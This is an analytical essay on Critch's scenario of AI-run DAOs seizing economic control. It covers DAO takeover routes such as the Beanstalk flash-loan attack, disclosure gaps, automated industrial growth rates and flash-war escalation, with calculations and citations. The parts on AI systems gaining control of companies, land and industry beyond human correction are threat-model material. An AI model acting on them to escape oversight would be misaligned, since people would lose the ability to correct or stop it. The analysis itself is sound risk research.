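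### Control without ownership

Owning shares is one of several ways to control a company. A lender can forbid a borrower from selling assets or taking on more debt, and can seize the collateral if the borrower breaks the terms. A customer with an exclusive contract for a mine's whole output decides who gets the metal, even though the owners keep every share. Voting power can also differ from ownership. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder can outvote all the others with 10% of the shares. A firm that runs its orders, payroll and stock control on one supplier's software may have to accept whatever terms that supplier sets.

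The DAOs in Critch's scenario gain control mostly through contracts and others' dependence on them, months before one of them buys any real estate companies. Takeover law mainly covers those later purchases.

Some laws define control more broadly. Under the UK's *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, a buyer gains control of a company when its holding passes 25%, 50% or 75% of the shares or votes, when it can pass or block a class of resolution, or when it gains material influence over the company's policy. A buyer can also gain control of land, equipment or source code by acquiring a right to direct its use, which could cover some exclusive contracts. But the buyer must acquire some right or interest, so a company that gradually comes to rely on a DAO's software may give the DAO a lot of influence without any event that the Act covers.

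### Thirteen seconds at Beanstalk

The best-known fast seizure of a DAO was that of Beanstalk on 17 April 2022. Beanstalk ran a digital coin called Bean, which was meant to stay worth one dollar. People who deposited coins in its pools received votes on changes to its code. A change normally took a week, but an emergency function allowed it to take effect after 24 hours if two-thirds of the votes supported it.

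The day before, an attacker had proposed a change that would send the pools' assets to the attacker's wallet. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that the attacker disguised it as a donation to Ukraine. Once the 24 hours were over, the attacker used a flash loan to get the necessary votes. The borrower of a flash loan must repay it within the same blockchain transaction. If the repayment fails, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, so the lender takes almost no risk and asks for no collateral.

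The attacker borrowed about $1.04 billion in dollar-backed coins and deposited them in exchange for votes. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025), a paper on voting in DAOs, puts the attacker's share of the votes at 80%. The attacker then used the emergency function to run the hidden code, collected the assets and repaid the loan, all in one transaction of more than 20 operations. *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (Morris, 2022) reports that the theft took 13 seconds, roughly the time it then took to add one block of transactions to the Ethereum blockchain.

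The security firm PeckShield estimated the loss at $182 million but thought the attacker kept only about $80 million. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), the developers' statement, puts the theft of users' assets at about $77 million. Loss estimates are higher partly because they include 36 million Beans at their old price. The attack destroyed confidence in the coin, and two days later a Bean traded at 6.5 cents, so those Beans would have sold for little more than $2 million.

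The attacker held a majority for moments but kept the proceeds, because Beanstalk counted newly acquired votes immediately and carried out the result automatically. The 24-hour wait was supposed to give people time to object. The developers noticed the proposal and found it "very strange", but they didn't realise it was an attack. A waiting period helps only if someone uses it to work out what is happening and has the power to intervene.

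*Balancing Security and Liquidity* proposes giving more voting weight to tokens that people have held for longer. If a DAO averaged each voter's holdings over 30 days, $1 billion held for 13 seconds would carry the same weight as $5,000 held all month. This would defeat an attacker using a flash loan, but a buyer willing to hold the tokens for long enough could still win the vote. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, points out that many DAOs already have holders large enough to take them over, and that a simple majority can often vote itself the whole treasury. A buyer can then profit if a majority of the tokens costs less than the treasury contains. Company law generally forbids majority shareholders from taking a company's assets this way without paying the minority.

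### Buying a listed company

An investor who bought most of a listed company's shares in one second couldn't use them to take control right away. Shareholders vote at meetings, and the company sets the list of eligible voters days or weeks beforehand. If only a third of the directors stand for election each year, replacing most of the board can take two annual meetings. The investor would also have had to pass several legal waiting periods to get that far.

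In the United States, anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must generally disclose it within five business days. The SEC's *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023) shortened the deadline from ten days. Investors who don't seek control can qualify for looser rules. After the first disclosure, an investor seeking control must report any material change within two business days, according to the eCFR's *Filing of amendments to Schedules 13D or 13G*. Someone who wants the whole company usually makes a tender offer, a public offer to buy shares from all holders at a stated price. In April, an order from the SEC (2026) cut the minimum period for such an offer from 20 business days to 10 when the target has agreed to the deal and the buyer pays a fixed price in cash. The 20-day minimum applies again if a rival bidder appears.

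Large deals must also clear competition review, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department run in the United States. CFIUS, a committee of US government departments, examines foreign purchases for security risks. The European Commission's *Mergers procedures* gives the EU's timetable for competition review, and Ashurst's *UK national security and investment control regime* gives Britain's timetable for security review.

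| Step | Standard period | If officials want a closer look |
|---|---|---|
| US tender offer | 20 business days, or 10 for an agreed cash offer | Not applicable |
| US competition review | 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer | The companies supply more documents, then wait 30 days (10 for a cash tender offer) |
| US foreign-investment review | 45 days | 45 more, then 15 for the President |
| EU competition review | 25 working days | 90 more, with extensions of 15 or 20 |
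| UK security review | 30 working days | 30 more, then up to 45, with further extensions possible |

When officials have doubts, the delay is longer than these periods suggest. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) tells clients to expect a full CFIUS filing, including preparation, to add three and a half to five months to a deal. EU member states still screen foreign investment under differing rules, and a new regulation meant to bring those rules closer together applies only from 17 January 2028, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation* (2026).

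A board that opposes a takeover can add its own obstacle, called a poison pill. If the buyer's stake passes a set level, often 10% to 20%, every other shareholder can buy new shares at a steep discount, which shrinks the buyer's percentage and makes control far more expensive. US boards can adopt a poison pill within a day without asking shareholders. Twitter's board adopted one in April 2022, the day after Elon Musk announced a bid. British boards generally need shareholders' approval for one.

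However, if the target's board is willing and no regulator objects, a buyer with cash can own a US company little more than two weeks after launching the offer. The waiting periods run at the same time, so a DAO that bid for 50 companies on the same day wouldn't have to wait 50 times as long, but it would be relying on officials being unable to examine 50 bids properly. A DAO buying land might not need to file at all, because the FTC notes that purchases of some types of real property are exempt.

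### Porsche's hidden stake in Volkswagen

Disclosure rules also have gaps. Porsche began buying Volkswagen shares in 2005, when Volkswagen was many times its size. On 26 October 2008, it announced that it held 42.6% of the voting shares and had cash-settled options on another 31.5%. A cash-settled option pays the holder the gain on a share without delivering the share, and German law at the time didn't require investors to disclose it. But banks that sell such options usually buy the shares to protect themselves and can sell them to the option holder later, so Porsche had in effect reserved the shares without appearing to own them.

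The state of Lower Saxony held another 20%, so less than 6% of the shares remained for everyone else. Investors who had bet on a falling price had borrowed and sold about twice that many, and now had to buy shares to return them. The price rose from about €210 on Friday to more than €1,000 on Tuesday, which briefly made Volkswagen the most valuable listed company in the world.

Porsche had borrowed heavily and couldn't finish the takeover when credit dried up in the financial crisis. Volkswagen ended up buying Porsche's car business, while the holding company behind Porsche kept a majority of Volkswagen's votes. Porsche came close to taking control of Europe's largest carmaker while the public record showed less than half of what it had secured. It took three years to build that position, so the case is evidence of how well an investor can conceal its position rather than of how fast control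 can change hands.

Germany has since extended its disclosure rules to such options. In the United States, the SEC considered a rule that would have treated certain holders of cash-settled derivatives as owners of the shares. It decided instead to issue guidance on when existing law already covers them.

Many DAOs could also each stay below the disclosure threshold. Eleven DAOs with 4.9% each would hold 53.9% of a company, and none would have to disclose its stake unless the law treated them as a group. If DAOs learned to vote together without communicating, much as Dou, Goldstein and Ji's simulated traders learned to collude, a regulator might struggle to show they were acting as a group.

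### Can software own property?

Software can make the decisions for a company that owns a house, although no legal system treats the software itself as a person that can own one. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in the mid-2010s that US law already permits a company with no human members. In his scheme, a founder forms a limited liability company (LLC) as its only member, writes an operating agreement that binds it to follow a program's decisions, transfers assets to it and withdraws. The LLC still exists and can hold property, sign contracts and sue, but no human owner can overrule the program.

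Whether an LLC can continue without members depends on the wording of state laws, many of which dissolve an LLC that has had none for 90 days. Bayern thinks an operating agreement can override that rule in some states. A court might well disagree, since legislators wrote these laws for businesses run by people. A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) could avoid the question by paying a human owner to follow its instructions, although that person could later refuse or receive a court order.

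Some states have given DAOs a legal form of their own. Since 2021 Wyoming has let a DAO register as an LLC and be managed by software. The DAO must keep a registered agent in the state to receive legal papers, and one managed by software can be set up only if its smart contracts can be changed. These conditions give the authorities someone to contact and some chance of enforcing a court order.

DAOs that never register can also be sued. The founders of a crypto trading platform transferred it to its token holders, partly in the hope of putting it out of regulators' reach. The token holders later renamed their organisation Ooki DAO. The CFTC sued the DAO in September 2022 and served the papers through the website's help chat and an online forum. Nobody defended the DAO in court, and in June 2023 a federal court in California entered a default judgment against it. The court held that the DAO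 was an unincorporated association that could be sued as a "person" under US commodities law. It fined the DAO $643,542, barred it from trading and ordered its website shut down. Because of the default, no opponent tested the court's reasoning. Enforcing such a judgment also requires finding the DAO's money or the people who run its servers.

### From $1 million to $1 trillion in 180 days

Critch doesn't say how much money his property-buying DAO has, but buying control of many major real estate companies could plausibly take hundreds of billions of dollars. Suppose a DAO starts with $1 million and wants $1 trillion by day 180. Its wealth must grow a millionfold, which is just under 20 doublings:

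log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9, and 180 days / 19.9 ≈ 9 days per doubling

Growing about 8% a day, the DAO would have $1 billion on day 90 and $100 billion on day 150, and half the final sum would arrive in the last nine days. The early doublings are believable, since small crypto ventures have grown that fast. The last one would require a source for another $500 billion in nine days.

Trading profits from short-term price moves come largely at other traders' expense, so others would have to lose close to that amount, which is 26 times the value of all the positions that exchanges closed in the record crypto crash of October 2025. Profitable trades also run out. Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund, perhaps the most successful trading fund ever, has averaged about 66% a year before fees, which would double its money every 16 months. Its managers have kept it at around $10 billion because larger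 trades would move prices against them, a limit that better predictions alone wouldn't remove.

Relying on commissions looks no easier. A DAO that took 1% of each deal would need to broker $50 trillion of deals in those nine days, or about 40% of what the world economy produces in a year.

Paper wealth can grow much faster. If a DAO holds most of a digital coin and the price of the few coins that trade rises a thousandfold, the DAO's recorded wealth rises about as much. It can't sell many coins at that price, as the case of Bean shows, but it may be able to buy companies with them if the sellers expect the price to hold. In 2000 the internet company AOL agreed to buy Time Warner, which had several times its revenue, with its own highly valued shares. Investors' enthusiasm is therefore the most plausible source of a very fast rise, although that enthusiasm can disappear just as fast.

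Large purchases also move prices. Traders often use a rough rule:

price rise ≈ daily volatility × √(shares bought / shares normally traded in a day)

Suppose a company's share price typically moves 2% a day and 0.5% of its shares change hands daily. Buying half the company means buying 100 days' worth of trading, so the price would rise by about 2% × √100 = 20%. Traders have tested this square-root rule mainly on much smaller orders, so the 20% is only a guide. Time is a greater obstacle than price, because a buyer who took a tenth of each day's trading to avoid attention would need 1,000 trading days, or about four years. Even a buyer who bought as many shares each day as the whole market normally trades would gain only another 2.5% in the five business days between reaching a 5% stake and having to disclose it. Anyone who wants control within weeks therefore has to make a public offer.

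A buyer can control a company with less money by buying it through a chain of holding companies. Suppose it buys 51% of a holding company whose only asset is 51% of another, and so on through four levels to a group worth $1 trillion. The buyer pays 0.51⁴ × $1 trillion, or about $68 billion, and other investors supply the rest. A DAO that doubled its money every nine days would have $68 billion on day 145. The chain would save it only five weeks, because it would need only about four more doublings to reach $1 trillion. A buyer whose money grew at Medallion's rate would save more than five years.

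### Undoing a fast transfer

Whether anyone can reverse a transfer depends largely on who keeps the record. In June 2016 an attacker diverted about 3.6 million ether, then worth about $50 million, from the DAO, a leaderless investment fund. The fund's code kept the attacker from withdrawing the money for several weeks, which gave Ethereum users time to decide what to do. Most agreed to adopt a changed record that returned the money, while a minority kept the old record, which still exists as a separate currency.

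Beanstalk had no such delay between the vote and the loss of the money. Its developers paused the system afterwards and offered to let the attacker keep 10% in exchange for returning the rest, but the attacker was already sending the ether through Tornado Cash, a service that hides where coins came from. The developers also gave control of the code to a wallet that needs several people's signatures, and destroyed the Beans left in the contract used for the attack. Blockworks quotes them as saying they couldn't remove the Beans the attacker held, more than a third of the total, and would have to issue a new coin. Circle, by contrast, can freeze the USDC at any address, so a DAO that kept its money in USDC would depend on Circle's cooperation.

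Governments have longer to undo company acquisitions. Under the UK's *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, an acquisition that requires approval is void if completed without it. For most other acquisitions, the government can open a review up to five years later, provided it acts within six months of learning about the deal. It then has 30 working days to assess the deal, plus 45 more if needed. US authorities can also make a foreign buyer give a company back.

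Cancelling the claim doesn't restore the company. By then the buyer may have copied its designs, sold its land to someone else, dismissed its engineers or signed ten-year contracts in its name. Competition authorities review large mergers before they close partly because merged companies are hard to separate.

### Could the outcome be fixed before the factories exist?

Production may lag far behind ownership, but some would argue that the delay offers little protection. By the time factories appeared, contracts would already have allocated the ore, machine tools and power connections. Governments that wanted to build an alternative would find the capacity taken. Companies that had replaced their purchasing staff with a DAO's software would have trouble operating without it, and millions of people with free services or well-paid DAO contracts would oppose any interference.

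A buyer with a contract for ore still depends on miners, drivers and port workers to deliver it, and governments can order those workers to stop. Germany showed in 2022 how quickly a state can override an ownership claim. At the end of March, the Russian state gas company Gazprom gave up its German subsidiary, Gazprom Germania, which controlled the country's largest gas store. A little-known Russian company emerged as the new owner. On 4 April the German government gave the subsidiary's voting rights to the national network regulator, citing the unclear ownership and the lack of official approval. The new owner had no way to resist because the gas store and its staff were in Germany.

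Ending the subsidiary's dependence on Russian gas was harder. Russia soon stopped supplying it, and the German government had to lend it roughly €10 billion to buy replacement gas. This was possible because there were other sellers. Without them, the government would have controlled a storage company with little gas.

A supplier has decisive power over people when replacing its supply would take longer than they can manage without it. Suppose a country has enough food for three months, a DAO's farms grow most of the rest, and restarting production without the DAO's machines would take a year. Seizing the farms would risk famine if the DAO could switch the machines off. Seizing the DAO's free houses would be much less risky, because finished houses remain usable without their builder.

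In the first six months of Critch's story, human companies still mine the materials and build the plants. Governments could freeze accounts, void purchases and order work to stop, and the harm from doing so would be real but bearable. So the claim that the outcome is already fixed is weak for this period, unless companies can no longer operate without the DAOs' software. The claim is much stronger once robots run the farms and mines, because governments can then no longer regain control by giving orders to human workers.

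## How fast automated industry could grow

How long a machine economy would still need human workers depends on how quickly machines can build more machines. In the second year of Critch's story, machines build more machines in hours. Estimates of the doubling time based on real industry range from about four months to four years.

### The story's own numbers

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a factory takes about six hours to assemble and then gives rise to five more each day, until its resources run out and it shuts down. If none shuts down, one factory becomes six after a day and 36 after two. The doubling time, in which the number becomes twice as large, is

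24 hours × ln 2 / ln 6 ≈ 9.3 hours

Critch doesn't give the size of a factory. Suppose each covers one hectare. The Earth has about 14.9 billion hectares of land, so the descendants of a single factory would cover all of it in

ln(14.9 billion) / ln 6 ≈ 13 days

Shutdowns would hardly slow this growth. If every factory built five more and closed after one day, the number of factories would still grow fivefold daily, and they would fill Earth's land in under 15 days. They would take up little space for most of that time. After ten days they would occupy 0.4% of the land, an area about the size of Ukraine.

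Materials would run short before land did. If each factory contains 1,000 tonnes of steel, the factories standing on day eight would contain about 1.7 billion tonnes, close to the world's annual steel production. The factories would have had to make five-sixths of that steel in the previous day.

The expansion in Critch's story takes months, so the story doesn't require growth this fast. Factories that doubled every ten days would fill the land in about 11 months.

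The housing figures are much less demanding. If a hundred thousand carpenters work in teams of ten, and each team finishes one house in a six-hour shift each day, they build 10,000 houses a day, as Critch says. That is 3.65 million a year, a little over twice what the United States completes. The later rate of 100,000 a day would house a billion people in seven years, at four people to a house. If each house had 6 kilowatts of solar panels, building at that rate would take about 220 gigawatts of panels a year, a little over a third of what the world installed in 2024.

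Getting enough robots would be harder. At the same pace of work, building 100,000 houses a day would take a million six-hour shifts a day, or 250,000 robots working around the clock. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and most of those can't yet do much useful work.

### What sets the doubling time

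A stock of machines can double only by producing everything that a second stock requires: goods of the same value, the materials and the energy. Call the time this takes the payback time, T. If the machines devote a share s of their output to reproduction and new machines start work at once, then

doubling time = ln 2 × T / s ≈ 0.69 × T / s

The factor is below 1 because the first new machines help to build the rest. Energy, steel and machine tools each have their own payback time, and the longest of these limits how fast the economy can grow.

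Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, applied this reasoning to energy in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts published in 2026. Today's silicon solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them. If all their power went into making more panels, the number of panels could double in just over eight months. If half of it went to other uses, doubling would take nearly 17 months.

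Building time adds to this. Suppose a panel starts work only after a delay τ, counted from when its makers spend the energy on it. The growth rate g then satisfies

g = (s / T) × e^(−gτ)

With a payback time of one year, a delay of six months and all power reinvested, g is about 0.70 per year and the doubling time is twelve months, compared with eight without the delay. Delay also limits the benefit of better panels. If the payback time fell to a tenth of a year, the panels could double in 25 days without a delay, but would take about three months with the six-month delay.

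These formulas rule out Critch's sixfold daily growth for anything like an ordinary factory. Growing sixfold in a day means doubling every 9.3 hours, which requires a payback time of at most 13.4 hours. Sunlight at a sunny site averages about 200 watts per square metre over day and night. Panels that convert a quarter of it, less some losses, would supply a one-hectare factory with about 400 kilowatts. In 13.4 hours, that would provide enough energy to make roughly 1.5 tonnes of steel. A factory containing 1,000 tonnes of steel would need just over a year to collect enough energy to make that much. It could import power, but the panels would take up land somewhere else.

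### Estimates for a fully automated economy

The estimate mentioned earlier of about one doubling a year comes from *The Industrial Explosion*, which Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar wrote for the research group Forethought in 2025. They expect AI first to direct human workers, then robots to replace those workers, and finally very small machines to build things from the molecules up. The yearly doubling applies to the robot factories, and they expect growth to speed up from there.

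*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar figure with a different method. Binder used official data on what each US industry buys from the others and how much equipment it uses. He assumed that robots and computers do all the work and that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. If the economy reinvests all its output, these data imply a maximum growth rate, because steelworks need machinery, machinery needs steel, and both need power. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds obstacles to growth one by one. Each row below includes the obstacles from the rows above it, and the doubling times are calculated from Binder's growth rates.

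| Obstacle added | Doubling time at today's working hours | Doubling time with plants running around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| None: labour is free | 14 months | 10 months |
| Robots and computers cost money | 15 months | 11 months |
| Minerals and energy become more expensive | 16 months | 12 months |
| Buildings and equipment take time to install | 18 months | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 36 months | 26 months |

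Robots add little because Binder assumes they are cheap. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour earns back its price in about six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts from this kind of return and concludes that the robot population could plausibly double within months, even if only the earnings of existing robots paid for new ones. The six-week estimate compares the robot's price with human wages and leaves out the factory the robot needs to work in, along with the factory's steel and power. The return would also fall once robots were common enough to push wages down.

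The figures in the table are for an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries. Machinery makes up about 1% of US output today, but it would make up 17% in that mix. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore models the transition. After full automation, machinery and metal production double within months, but energy production takes about four years to double and roughly two more to double again.

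Better use of known methods could speed up this growth. Machines don't need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments, and cheap robot labour would make it worthwhile to bring back older methods that used more workers and less equipment. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that these changes would cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. Binder is most confident about removing what only people need, and much less sure how far engineers could replace durable equipment with cheaper, short-lived versions.

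All these estimates start from robots that can do the physical work of industry. They don't predict when such robots will exist.

### Why many economists expect much less

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, call growth explosive when world output rises more than 30% a year, a rate that doubles output in about 2.6 years. They see about even odds of widespread automation followed by such growth this century. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) describes far lower forecasts, including a paper by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output is 4% higher by 2040.

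The main reason for the gap is what economists call weak links, slow tasks that hold back everything that depends on them. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person must still decide which one to invert. Growth accelerates only when machines have taken over the vast majority of such tasks.

Erdil and Besiroglu's model shows how much a few remaining tasks matter. Suppose people must still do a share f of all tasks, every worker moves to those tasks, and machines do the others almost without limit. Output then rises by a factor of

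(1 / f)^(1 + 1/r)

Here r measures how badly a shortage in one task holds up the others. If people keep a tenth of the tasks and r is 1, output rises 100-fold. If they keep a quarter and r is 2, it rises only eightfold, and Erdil and Besiroglu think such a case could plausibly prevent explosive growth. When r is very large, the factor shrinks toward 1/f, where f is the share of tasks people keep. Binder relies on this case in replying to the objection, arguing that if people had to do one task in 20, workers freed from other tasks could fill those jobs until production had grown 20-fold.

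The formula doesn't account for how long workers take to move into new jobs. A lawyer can't learn to maintain mining equipment in a week, so even if only a small share of tasks still need humans, those tasks could stop an economy from doubling every month. Twentyfold growth is also only a little over four doublings.

But the two camps partly measure different things. Economists forecast total output, which includes nursing, teaching and court cases. Binder counts physical production, and a closed loop of mines and factories doesn't depend on services like nursing. Slow growth in services could therefore hold down the official growth figures while the machine economy doubled every year. The weak links that matter for a flash economy are those inside the loop, such as a mine that still needs human mechanics.

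### Bottlenecks

**Mining and power.** Mining is only about 1% of US output, so Binder finds that even large increases in its cost slow growth very little. Oil is the exception. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that producing the equipment for an economy four times as large would largely exhaust the world's oil reserves. Running everything on solar power and batteries would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to 18, not counting construction delays, and nuclear power would lengthen it to 17. Cheap power alone wouldn't speed up growth much. In one of Binder's later calculations, making energy free cuts the doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half, because steel and machine tools then limit growth.

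**Chip plants.** Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* disputed whether chips would be the main bottleneck. One argued that extra money might not expand such a complex industry quickly because of its long lead times. Binder replied that chip production needs only a small part of an economy's equipment, so builders could make up for long lead times by starting more plants, but conceded that the industry data might hide a bottleneck. Starting more plants works only if growth is moderate. If a chip plant takes two years to build, builders must start enough plants for an economy four times as large if the economy doubles every year, and about 17 million times as large if it doubles every month.

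**Construction.** Denain and Rivière estimate that building a robot factory would take six to nine months in China, if cost were not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's Shanghai plant produced trial cars eight months after construction began. Converting an existing car plant in the United States can take six to ten months. Robot crews could speed up construction by working at night and bringing prefabricated parts, but concrete would still need time to harden and new production lines would still need testing.

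**Transport.** Ore, metal, parts and finished machines usually travel separately. A container ship takes about a month to get from China to northern Europe, and Critch's factories would run out of land in less than half that time. A fast machine economy would have to put its mines, smelters and workshops close together, which few existing industries do.

**Land and heat** would limit growth later. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that people have built on about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and that sunlight could support roughly a thousand times today's energy use. The built-up area could therefore double about six times before it filled the habitable land. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. If nuclear reactors supplied a hundred times today's energy use, they would release about 4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, similar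 to the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar panels would add less heat, since the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway. Machines could keep running in heat that ruined harvests, so heat might not limit growth until after it had harmed people.

### Duckweed, bacteria and better machines

Some organisms reproduce far faster than any factory. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that floating duckweed plants can double their mass in less than 48 hours, and that one bacterium, *Vibrio natriegens*, reportedly doubles in under ten minutes. Critch's factories would fall between the two. These organisms show that no law of physics prevents complex things from copying themselves within hours. Engineers might even do better than evolution, which can't favor a change that is very harmful in the short term, even if it would lead to faster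 reproduction later.

But a bacterium copies only itself, using nutrients dissolved around it, and it grows fastest in warm broth that people have prepared. An automated industry would also have to smelt metal, send electricity across a country and build robot arms. Nor can a bacterium sustain its fastest growth. If the descendants of one cell kept doubling every ten minutes, they would outweigh the Earth in less than a day, so in practice they run out of food within hours.

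The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a better idea of how fast advanced industry might grow. Binder designed a solar power system to reproduce quickly rather than last for decades. Its panels are thin plastic films that roll out across the ground and last a year. In about ten days, the system generates as much energy as was used to make it, including its batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines. Counting the factories that make it and the time to build them, the system could double in about 16 days at best. Other versions have doubling times of 9 to 23 days.

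This is close to the ten-day doubling that would fit Critch's story, but it covers only energy. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips could be slower because they need longer supply chains. The panels use a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and researchers have tested one battery material for only hundreds of hours, though it would have to last a year.

An industry of miniature machines might grow faster than one of full-sized machines. An engineer commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that most industrial processes run about five times as fast when everything is five times smaller, and estimated a doubling time of five weeks. Ovens and electric motors don't follow this rule, and the small machines would eventually have to build full-sized ones. A flash economy that relied on any of these technologies would have to develop them and make the first copies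 in ordinary factories.

### What industries have achieved

Measured growth rates are a check on these calculations. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. The fighter-plane and robot figures come from Denain and Rivière. The data-centre figure is based on the International Energy Agency's report of about 12% growth a year.

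| What grew | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots made per year | 2022–2025 | 6 months |
| US fighter planes made per year | Second World War | 8 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | Since 2024 | 9 months |
| Solar capacity installed worldwide | 2022–2024 | About 2.5 years |
| Electricity used by data centres | 2017–2024 | About 6 years |
| Robotic arms made per year | 2022–2025 | About 8 years |

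The fastest rates had special causes. Humanoid production started from almost nothing, and buyers want most of the robots for research or marketing. The United States made fighter planes quickly in part by converting car factories, which it could do only once. Chip figures rise partly because each new chip computes more, so the number of chips grows more slowly. The United States had to build its wartime synthetic rubber industry nearly from scratch, which took four years even with huge government funding.

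A single site can grow much faster than an industry. In 2024 the AI company xAI set up a data centre with 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days. It used an existing factory building and bought chips that other companies had already made. A rich DAO could do the same for a while by outbidding other buyers for machines and parts, but the supply would soon run short. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world's current output of one type of precision gear would limit production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, even if every gear went into one.

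*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold. Together these trends would let the number of AI workers grow 25-fold a year, doubling about every two and a half months. A flash economy could therefore add AI planners and negotiators several times as fast as it added chips to run them, and much faster than it added power stations.

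### Which steps could take weeks

| Step in the story | Critch's timing | What the evidence allows |
|---|---|---|
| Design new machines | Days 90–120 | Weeks for the plans, longer to test prototypes |
| Start work on plants | By month 6 | Weeks at sites that are ready |
| Finish the first plants | Not stated | 6–10 months for conversions and the fastest new plants, 2 years or more for most Western ones |
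| Build 10,000 houses a day | Months 6–12 | Possible within a year if people do most of the work |
| Build 100,000 houses a day with robots | End of month 12 | Probably several years |
| Double energy production | Not stated | About 4 years after full automation |
| Cover the land with factories | Months in year two | Decades at one doubling a year |

The last row depends on how much industry the DAOs start with. One hectare of factories would need about 34 doublings to cover the land. If the DAOs began with 1% of the world's built-up land, they would need about 13. Those 13 doublings would take 13 years at one a year, but about four months if the whole economy could double every nine days, like the fastest version of Binder's solar power system.

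People could lose control long before factories covered the land. If automated firms started with 1% of the world's industrial output and doubled their output every year while everyone else's stayed the same, they would produce half of the total after nearly seven years. At Binder's fastest rate for known methods, one doubling every four months, it would take a little over two years.

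## Flash war, the military version

In a flash war, automated systems start or escalate the fighting by mistake, faster than people can stop it. A nuclear war could do irreversible damage in under an hour, while automated industry would probably need years to outgrow everyone else's. Critch told two very short stories about flash wars alongside his story about a flash economy.

### Two ways to start a war by mistake

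*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* gives two versions of a story in which two countries build AI systems to watch each other's weapons, each hoping this will deter the other from attacking. In the version without people, each country sets its system to annihilate the enemy and the enemy's allies if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In the version with people, each country appoints a team to watch the system's output and publicly instructs the team to retaliate in the same way. A malfunction misinforms one team, and the resulting war again kills everyone.

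The endings match because each country deters the other by threatening to retaliate. Deterrence works only if the enemy expects retaliation, so a country has a reason to give its officers orders to retaliate that leave little room for doubt. An officer who obeys such an order does exactly what the automatic system would have done. Critch accepts that more reliable detection would make these wars less likely, but he also considers the mutual threats, deep distrust and lack of any way to de-escalate to be essential causes.

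A person in the loop therefore helps only as far as that person is able and willing to disagree with the display. Suppose each country's system has a 1% chance per year of wrongly reporting an attack, and every false report starts a war. With two systems running for 50 years, the chance of war is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The chance falls to about 10% if officers reject nine out of ten false reports, but it is still about 60% if they reject only one in ten.

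Time pressure makes it harder for a commander to disagree with a machine. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* describes a hypothetical system that reports Russian tanks crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land between Poland and Lithuania, and proposes several responses. A commander with only minutes to choose can't check the report and may trust the machine. Three US officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), wrote a fictional history in which American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange although neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons.

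### Scharre and the stock market

The term "flash war" goes back to Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon. His *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) compared such weapons with the trading programs in the 2010 flash crash. Trading firms don't show each other their algorithms, so nobody can test beforehand how the programs will interact. Rival armies keep their software secret too, and they try to deceive and hack each other's systems. By 2018 Scharre was using "flash war" for the military equivalent of a flash crash, in a talk on his book (*Army of None*, Carnegie Council, 2018) and in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018).

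Scharre measures the danger of an automated weapon by how much damage it could do before a person corrects it, which depends on how destructive the weapon is and how long the correction takes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Patriot missile-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in only 11 engagements. People were in the loop both times and failed to prevent either mistake, but they could halt the system afterwards. A fully autonomous version might have kept firing at friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles.

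### How the loop escalates

A flash war needs a repeating sequence in which one side's system detects something, classifies it as a threat and responds, and the other side's system does the same with that response. A small version happened in Iraq the day after a Patriot shot down a British Tornado. A Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired on the radar and destroyed it. Nobody died, and the exchange ended there because both were on the same side.

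Enemies have more reason to keep escalating. In an example from the United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed*, an AI system estimates a 70% chance that a rival will attack, so it adopts a defensive stance. The rival's system treats the stance as preparation for an attack and reacts, and its reaction seems to confirm the first system's estimate.

The estimate can start much lower. Suppose countries A and B each run a system that puts the odds of an imminent attack at 1 to 1,000. A's sensor then falsely reports a signal that is 100 times as likely before a real attack as at other times. A's odds rise to 1 to 10, or about 9%, and A raises its alert level. Each system treats any rise in the other country's alert level as 20 times as likely before an attack as at other times, so it multiplies its odds by 20 whenever it detects one.

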